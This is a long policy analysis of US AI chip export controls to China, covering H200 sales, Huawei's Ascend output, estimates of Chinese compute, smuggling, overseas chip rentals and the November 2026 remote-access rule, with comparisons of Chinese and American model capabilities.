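If every H200 sold in one quarter had replaced Huawei chips, the sales would have displaced about an eighth of Huawei's 2025 output on the figures most favourable to Huawei, and more than all of it on the least favourable. That range is too wide to support any claim about Huawei's growth. The true effect was probably smaller, because Beijing rationed the H200 in a way that protected Huawei.

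Chinese officials treated training and inference differently. They allowed H200s for training, which Huawei's chips do least well, and reserved much of the inference market for domestic chips. Training is hard to move to new hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly and reliably for months. Inference is easier to move because a company can spread it over many small groups of chips.

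*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested an Ascend inference system on a working telephone network in June 2026. The system handled long inputs, a task that needs fast memory and therefore suits the H200. The test shows Huawei gaining the kind of practical experience that American sales were supposed to deny it, though a test by Huawei and a state-owned customer doesn't prove that the system was better or cheaper.

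Nvidia argues that its absence from China has helped Huawei and other competitors. In its August filing, it said its "effective foreclosure" from the country had let competitors build larger communities of developers and customers. This is plausible, but Nvidia is an interested party. It also blames American export controls for the foreclosure, though it says in the same filing that Beijing restricted the sales Washington had licensed.

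### Did they slow Beijing's push for self-reliance?

Beijing kept discouraging companies from buying Nvidia chips after the United States offered the H20 and then the H200. The exceptions it made in 2026 show that it would accept some American chips when Chinese companies were short of computing power, but it still controlled how many came in and how companies used them. Nothing in the record suggests that the licences led Beijing to spend less on domestic chips or to guarantee Huawei fewer customers.

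Supporters of sales can reply that Washington offered the chips too late and changed its terms too often. Lutnick's public remark about addiction was also unlikely to persuade Chinese officials to accept them. On this view, the earlier controls destroyed the trust that dependence requires, and steady sales from 2022 might have preserved Nvidia's position.

Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, described the American pattern similarly when he told the state newspaper Global Times: "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." The newspaper has an obvious interest in promoting domestic chips, but the events of 2025 and 2026 fit his description fairly well. They also weaken the case for trying again to keep China dependent by selling it chips, because no administration can promise that its successor will keep selling.

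Supporters of denial conclude from the same events that Beijing took what it wanted, getting H200s for training, where it most needed help, while keeping inference customers for domestic chipmakers. Pottinger had told Congress in January to reverse the policy and put "durable guardrails" in place. The small deliveries limited the damage he and others feared, but Beijing was largely responsible for keeping them small. If Chinese officials had approved the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, American policy as it stood in October might have let most of them through.

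This is the more convincing reading of the policy Washington actually followed. A plan to make China dependent needs Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing cooperated only where dependence was hardest to avoid. But the trial cannot show how large, steady sales would have affected Huawei. Substantial deliveries lasted only a few months, while a chip factory takes years to plan and build, and a large company may take just as long to move its software. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the sales, and Beijing's support for domestic chips was also changing over the same period.

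The halt may be a better test of how dependent China already is. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in China, told Global Times that existing H20s and H200s could support Chinese companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months. Chen expects greater difficulty when they need larger clusters to train their next flagship models, which would be between May and November 2027 if Nvidia's shipments do not resume. If companies then trained their best models on Ascend chips, that would show that leaving Nvidia was easier than Huang expected, while long delays would show that he was right about how hard it is to switch.

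## How far denial holds back Chinese AI

China is clearly short of AI computing power, and its own chipmakers cannot yet make up the shortfall. How far this has held back its AI models is less clear. By most measures, the best Chinese models are only about four to seven months behind the best American ones on the market.

### How much computing power China has

The computing power available to Chinese companies is hard to measure because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't say who rents their chips. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

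To add up different chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" based on their top speed at 8 bits. A chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has slower memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, which count as only about 224,000 H100s because the measure ignores their fast memory.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

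| Where the chips come from | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access, mostly to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. For smuggled chips and chips used remotely, ChinaTalk ran simulations that combined many plausible guesses, and these estimates are sensitive to news. The estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 when prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Super Micro of a $2.6 billion smuggling plot.

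Others think smugglers moved more. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s if each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

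There are some checks on the total. A second ChinaTalk writer, working independently, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the official meant 16-bit operations, that comes to:

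(1.59 × 10^21) ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

Excluding remote access, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch.

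According to Epoch's figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts the ratio at about six, counting all the compute available to Chinese companies. The estimates quoted earlier range from five to twelve times, probably in part because analysts disagree about whether to count rented chips.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute that Chinese chipmakers have produced, going by ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output should equal about 23 million, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is:

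880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Even at the extremes of Epoch's error range, the share is only 6 percent.

Epoch gets its estimate by working out how much memory Huawei can obtain. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese companies make very little HBM, so Huawei's 2026 output depends on a mixture of sources:

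| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before Washington restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would still be only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. This is good evidence that an export control can limit Chinese chip production, but the stockpile delayed the effect by about two years.

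The memory shortage also weakens Jensen Huang's claim that China has plenty of spare chipmaking capacity. A factory with idle machines can make more processors, but Huawei can't sell them as fast AI chips without the memory they need.

China may expand its memory production quickly. In an optimistic Epoch scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

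Chinese developers themselves have complained about chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a leaked session with investors, he estimated that it takes about four of Huawei's Ascend chips to match one Nvidia Blackwell, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The newsletter's own estimate for Huawei's newest chips is 4.5 to 5.1. DeepSeek's researchers found that the older Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

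These comparisons leave out how hard Chinese chips are to use. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### What one quarter of Nvidia's sales adds

At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 come to about 80,000 H200s. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Compared with Huawei's output for the whole of 2026, the quarter's sales come to:

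80,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 9 percent

This is about five weeks of Huawei's production. The share would be 11 percent at $25,000 a chip and 7 percent at $40,000.

If the comparison excludes the Ascends that use slower memory or foreign HBM, 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM remain. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 120,000 H100s. Nvidia's sales in one quarter would then match eight months of that production.

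Some of those H200s may not have reached the mainland. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered by early November. The others may be in Hong Kong, or Nvidia's revenue may include equipment that it sold with the chips.

Larger sales would matter far more. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would provide about two thirds as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output, and would raise ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute by about a fifth. If Washington licensed as many as a million chips, it allowed more compute than Huawei will produce in 2026.

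Chinese companies would also get a much better chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rule change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between models by taking one model's score on a set of tests and counting how many months earlier a leading model first scored that well. Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

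The gap between Chinese and US models on general tests can be small. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model scored 55 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The blogger Simon Willison notes that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. He adds that no open-weight model had previously done so well against frontier models.

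On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

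Public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test on purpose, or its questions can get into training data by accident.

Developers can also choose which test results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it released results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

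K3 still changed some people's estimates. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In May, Dario Amodei said China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that K3 arrived ten weeks later.

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's cyber capabilities within a week. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the results. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 percent. The institutes also asked K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.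 The best American models did much better on both:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited well enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so ordinary users would have got less out of them. K3's overall cyber score is also quite uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

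These scores show how much a six-month gap can matter. Models improve so quickly that one can take over a target computer in half the tests while another, six months behind, never does. However, K3 did complete one full attack on the simulated network, and anyone who downloads it can use it without Moonshot's permission.

### Why models are closer than computing power

If a model's ability depended only on the compute used to train it, Chinese models should be much further behind. The compute that large AI models demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to research that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. Suppose that Chinese developers train with a seventh as much compute as American ones. A factor of seven is about 2.8 doublings, so at one doubling every eight months Chinese models would be behind by:

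2.8 × 8 ≈ 22 months

But better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If both countries had the same methods, and these halved the requirement every eight months, the combined effect of better methods and growing compute would be like doubling compute every four months. The expected lag would then be about 11 months. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a large gap in compute can produce a fairly small gap in time.

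Chinese companies also find their own ways to use less memory and compute. DeepSeek trains with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. Moonshot changed how the layers of a model pass information to each other, and reported that this gave the same performance with 20 percent less training compute. Such methods alone don't close the gap, because American companies can copy any that their competitors publish.

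A follower also doesn't have to repeat its rivals' failed experiments. Interconnects attributes K3 to good work in known areas, such as data, algorithms and model design, rather than to one new idea. A company needs far less compute to do this than to discover what works.

Another way to follow cheaply is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this with their models. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens of output, going by the prices that Willison gives. (A token is a word or part of one.) A company that wanted a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would pay:

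5,000 × $20 = $100,000

That is very little compared with the cost of developing the model that wrote the answers. But distillation needs access to the better model, and it works best for catching up. It is hard to tell how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation, since a company that distils without permission has no reason to publish the details.

Some Chinese developers have also trained on chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. Moonshot is reportedly one of them. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, K3's success is weak evidence of what China could do without American chips.

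Chips in Southeast Asia can also help Chinese companies. The delay in sending data to and from China probably wouldn't prevent large training runs there, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk disagrees and doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips for such runs, citing this delay.

The measured gap also leaves out models that American companies have not released. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model autonomously found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. American companies can use such models in their own research months before outsiders can test them. The gap between the two countries' best systems is therefore probably larger than the tests show, although Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

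A shortage of chips limits the use of models more than it limits training. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H200s for 100 days, which is about 1 percent of the compute ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can reach. A run ten times larger would take about 10 percent. A country with few chips can therefore still train several excellent models, but it will have fewer chips left to run them.

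China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with a chip shortage limiting how many users they can serve, but they also charge less and give many of their models away. Foreign customers can run open-weight models on their own American chips, so a chip shortage in China doesn't stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. It does limit how much China's own companies, researchers and armed forces can do with them.

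### Whether Z.ai trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips

Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, reports spread that the company had trained it entirely on Huawei chips. Z.ai had a reason to try this, because the United States had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. If the reports are true, this would be a serious problem for the denial strategy, since later versions of GLM-5 became the best open-weight models at cyber tasks.

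Huawei certainly had enough chips. Z.ai gave GLM-5 about 40 billion active parameters, meaning the numbers that the model uses for each token, and trained it on about 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the main run needed about:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations

If a Huawei 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100 and runs at 40 percent of its own top speed, it does about 237 trillion operations a second. At that rate, about 3,300 of them could finish the run in 100 days. Huawei made hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips in 2025.

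The harder part would have been keeping thousands of Ascends working together for months, which DeepSeek and Huawei had failed to do with R2. Z.ai's announcement described running the finished model on Huawei's and other Chinese chips, which is much easier than training it. The company did say it had trained GLM-Image, a smaller model that makes pictures, on Ascends from start to finish. Some of the reports may have confused the two models.

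So the claim could be true, but public evidence doesn't establish it. Even if Z.ai used only Ascends, the chips probably weren't wholly Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A leading model trained on Ascends with SMIC processors and Chinese memory would be a better test, but Huawei is only starting to make those chips in quantity.

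### China without the controls

None of these measurements shows how much the controls have achieved, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China could buy all the chips it wanted. Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it hardly grew. Critics can say this means the controls failed, while supporters can reply that without them Chinese companies would have caught up or taken the lead.

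Even without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought fewer American chips than they could afford. Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, and it had wanted a domestic chip industry since before 2022. Some of the shortage is therefore Beijing's choice. The controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to find methods that make better use of their reduced compute.

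The timing makes the effects even harder to judge. A lost shipment of chips can take a year or two to affect new models, and the stockpile of foreign memory protected Huawei from the memory shortage until 2026. The shortage could therefore affect Chinese models in 2027 or 2028. If it doesn't, the case that compute is the bottleneck will be much weaker.

China has also been able to get around the controls. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up about half of its compute, so the results so far show only the effects of partial denial. In Rhodium Group's model, if Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead in compute would grow from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but fall to 5 times if it grew quickly.

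Rhodium also modelled a more permissive policy, under which Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. The American lead would then peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to 5 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 3 times if it grows fast. The lead in 2030 would be about the same under strict controls with fast growth in Chinese chip production as under permissive rules with slow growth.

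## Whether denial can be enforced: smuggling, overseas data centres and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies get around the chip controls by buying smuggled chips and renting chips in overseas data centres. Smuggling breaks American law, but renting was generally legal until BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Rhodium Group argues that Washington has to control both before any policy can work, even a permissive one. Selling China limited access to chips gives the United States little leverage if Chinese companies can get unlimited access elsewhere.

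### How much smugglers move

A typical smuggling scheme uses a company outside China that looks like an ordinary data-centre operator. The company orders Nvidia servers, declares that it will use them itself, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

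Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. It combined the two into an overall estimate of 660,000, about a third of the computing power inside China.

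The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but some of those chips may never have reached China. Suppose that half did. Epoch thinks investigators and journalists have detected somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a median guess of 25 percent:

| Share detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
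| 80 percent | 150,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 190,000 |
| 25 percent | 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 150,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,500,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment says that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of all the servers did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company linked to Jensen Huang's resignation. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The company denies wrongdoing, and courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations in Epoch's list.

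Smaller operations are probably harder to stop. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips through obscure suppliers. These numbers are tiny compared with Epoch's, but C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in public records.

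### Why enforcement has been slow

Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Within three weeks in spring 2026, prosecutors charged six men with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop.

Penalties have been small compared with the trade. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026. Of this, $252 million came from Applied Materials, an American company that had shipped chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The remaining $168 million is less than 7 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

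The Megaspeed case shows how long the government can take to act. Investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, so exporters need a licence to supply it. The department listed six related companies at the same time, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

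Some of the delay appears to have been deliberate. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce had also not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. It was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). More investigators would help with smuggling, but they cannot make up for the government's reluctance to act on their findings.

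Enforcement also depends on cooperation between governments. Singapore's home affairs ministry says American investigators did little to help with its inquiry into Super Micro despite repeated requests. Officials in Indonesia helped the FBI by raiding Megaspeed's subsidiary there, where they found server racks with no GPUs.

### Why renting was legal

BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The customer receives the results of a calculation, but no chip, software code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

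BIS could have restricted rentals indirectly by attaching conditions to chip export licences. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left the gap open deliberately, to keep the visibility, sales and leverage that supporters of renting also value.

ChinaTalk estimates that by 2026 Chinese companies were getting more than twice as much computing power from remote access as from smuggling. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that reported rentals alone could raise China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. Large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Carnegie Endowment expects much of the new capacity to serve Chinese customers.

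Rentals should be easier to control than smuggling, which relies on hiding the chips. A cloud company has a known address, written contracts and usually a need to buy more chips from Nvidia.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule restricts rentals by controlling the chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, even if the operator first uses the chips for, say, Thai customers and only later rents them to Alibaba.

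An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are networked sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Operators also have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, but this could be difficult to police because a company like ByteDance both recommends videos and trains advanced AI models.

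Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against companies that plan to expand, because BIS can refuse them new chips but cannot easily take back those they have. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal "contestable".

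A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The rule says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so Microsoft could equip its data centre in Malaysia without a licence. If that data centre provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the worldwide requirement would still apply.

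The rule probably does not affect rentals inside the United States. Selling chips to a data centre in Texas is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company, so BIS has few powers over the sale.

### What 758 H200s can do

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre could therefore provide 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

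At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H200s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which is far too long for a leading model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and those were older chips about a third as fast as an H200.

The cluster could still train a good model. Z.ai's GLM-5 needed about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which 758 H200s could perform in:

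(6.8 × 10^24) ÷ (758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10^7 seconds

That is about 260 days, though training with 8-bit numbers could shorten that considerably. A company could also use the cluster to test new training methods. An experiment a thousandth the size of a 10^26 run would take about four days.

The cluster could do much more with a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or 80 billion operations for a model like GLM-5. If the chips run at only 10 percent of their top speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, the cluster could produce:

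(758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.1) ÷ (80 × 10^9) ≈ 940,000 tokens a second

If each AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for almost 19,000 agents at once. The threshold therefore restricts training models much more than using them. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to "train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But one of the stronger arguments for denial is that China could run thousands of agents to search for software vulnerabilities, and a data centre below the threshold could do that.

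Companies may also try to combine several small rentals. To get the 29,000 H200s needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations, a Chinese developer would have to rent from 39 data centres, each just below the threshold. Splitting one training run across these sites would slow it, and might make the sites count as linked. AI agents can work separately, so splitting them across data centres would slow their work much less.

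If the rule ended every foreign rental, China could lose about a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates it can access. The actual loss will be smaller, since BIS may grant licences and some customers will stay below the threshold or hide who owns them.

### Who wrote the rule, and how others reacted

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, which was very unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

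Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed, and Rhodium Group describes the rule as Bessent's "Commerce coup". The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. However, if BIS still decides licence applications, as it normally does, it could weaken the rule by granting many licences or make it stricter than intended by delaying decisions.

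The government issued the rule before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. Operators therefore have to prepare for requirements that may change. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, said "It's still an interim rule" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. It also said it does not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared and did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment. Malaysia had already begun checking whether companies had re-exported chips.

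These governments have good reason to be polite, because Washington warns in the rule that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require more licences for exports to them, or blacklist entities there.

Beijing has called the spying allegations connected with Megaspeed "groundless". It could respond to tighter controls by restricting its own exports, and Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation may keep Washington from fully enforcing the controls.

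### Location checks and a law on rentals

Two bills in Congress would strengthen enforcement. One, the Chip Security Act, would use location tracking or inventory monitoring to counter smuggling. Companies can currently falsify the documents that auditors check or show inspectors replica servers that don't work, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI.

A location check could catch both tricks. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

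A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the lost signal would alert the exporter. Location checks would be less effective against chips already in China, and would not prevent the rental of chips in overseas data centres, because those chips stay where their owner says they are. The checks could also discourage legal sales, since Beijing has already cited American proposals for chip security features as a reason not to buy Nvidia's products.

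The Chip Security Act moved closer to a full vote in Congress on 26 March 2026 and may become law as part of the annual defence package.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals directly. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require licences for remote access and punish violations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026. The bill is not in the proposed defence package, unlike the AI OVERWATCH Act, which also covers remote access.

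The Remote Access Security Act would still add to the November rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would cover foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS would no longer need to wait for an operator to buy or transfer chips before acting, and could probably restrict rentals inside the United States too. A clear law would also be harder to challenge in court, and harder for a later administration to reverse, than a rule based on BIS's interpretation of its existing powers.

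### A narrower diffusion rule

In August 2026 the headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the planned measure a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The description is fair in some ways, since both rules restrict third countries to control what China can access, and both treat American data-centre operators better than most local ones.

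| | AI diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected | Licences worldwide, with caps for about 120 countries | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres anywhere abroad that serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Total chips a country may import | About 50,000 H200s through 2027 in the middle tier | No cap |
| Small quantities | About 1,700 H200s a year for a buyer without Chinese ownership | Up to 757 H200s provided to Chinese companies from one data centre |
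| Model weights | Control on the most advanced closed models | No control |

The diffusion rule and the November rule differ most in their purpose. The diffusion rule was also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, so it restricted even a Polish data centre with only Polish customers. The November rule does not restrict such a data centre, so it is easier to defend as a security measure and annoys fewer governments.

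The countries it does affect have a lot to lose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which discussed the earlier rule, warned that Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore had staked their AI ambitions on getting more computing power, and that limiting their access could encourage an alternative led by China. These countries can't easily switch to Huawei, which has few chips to export for now, and Chinese companies were going to pay for many of their new data centres.

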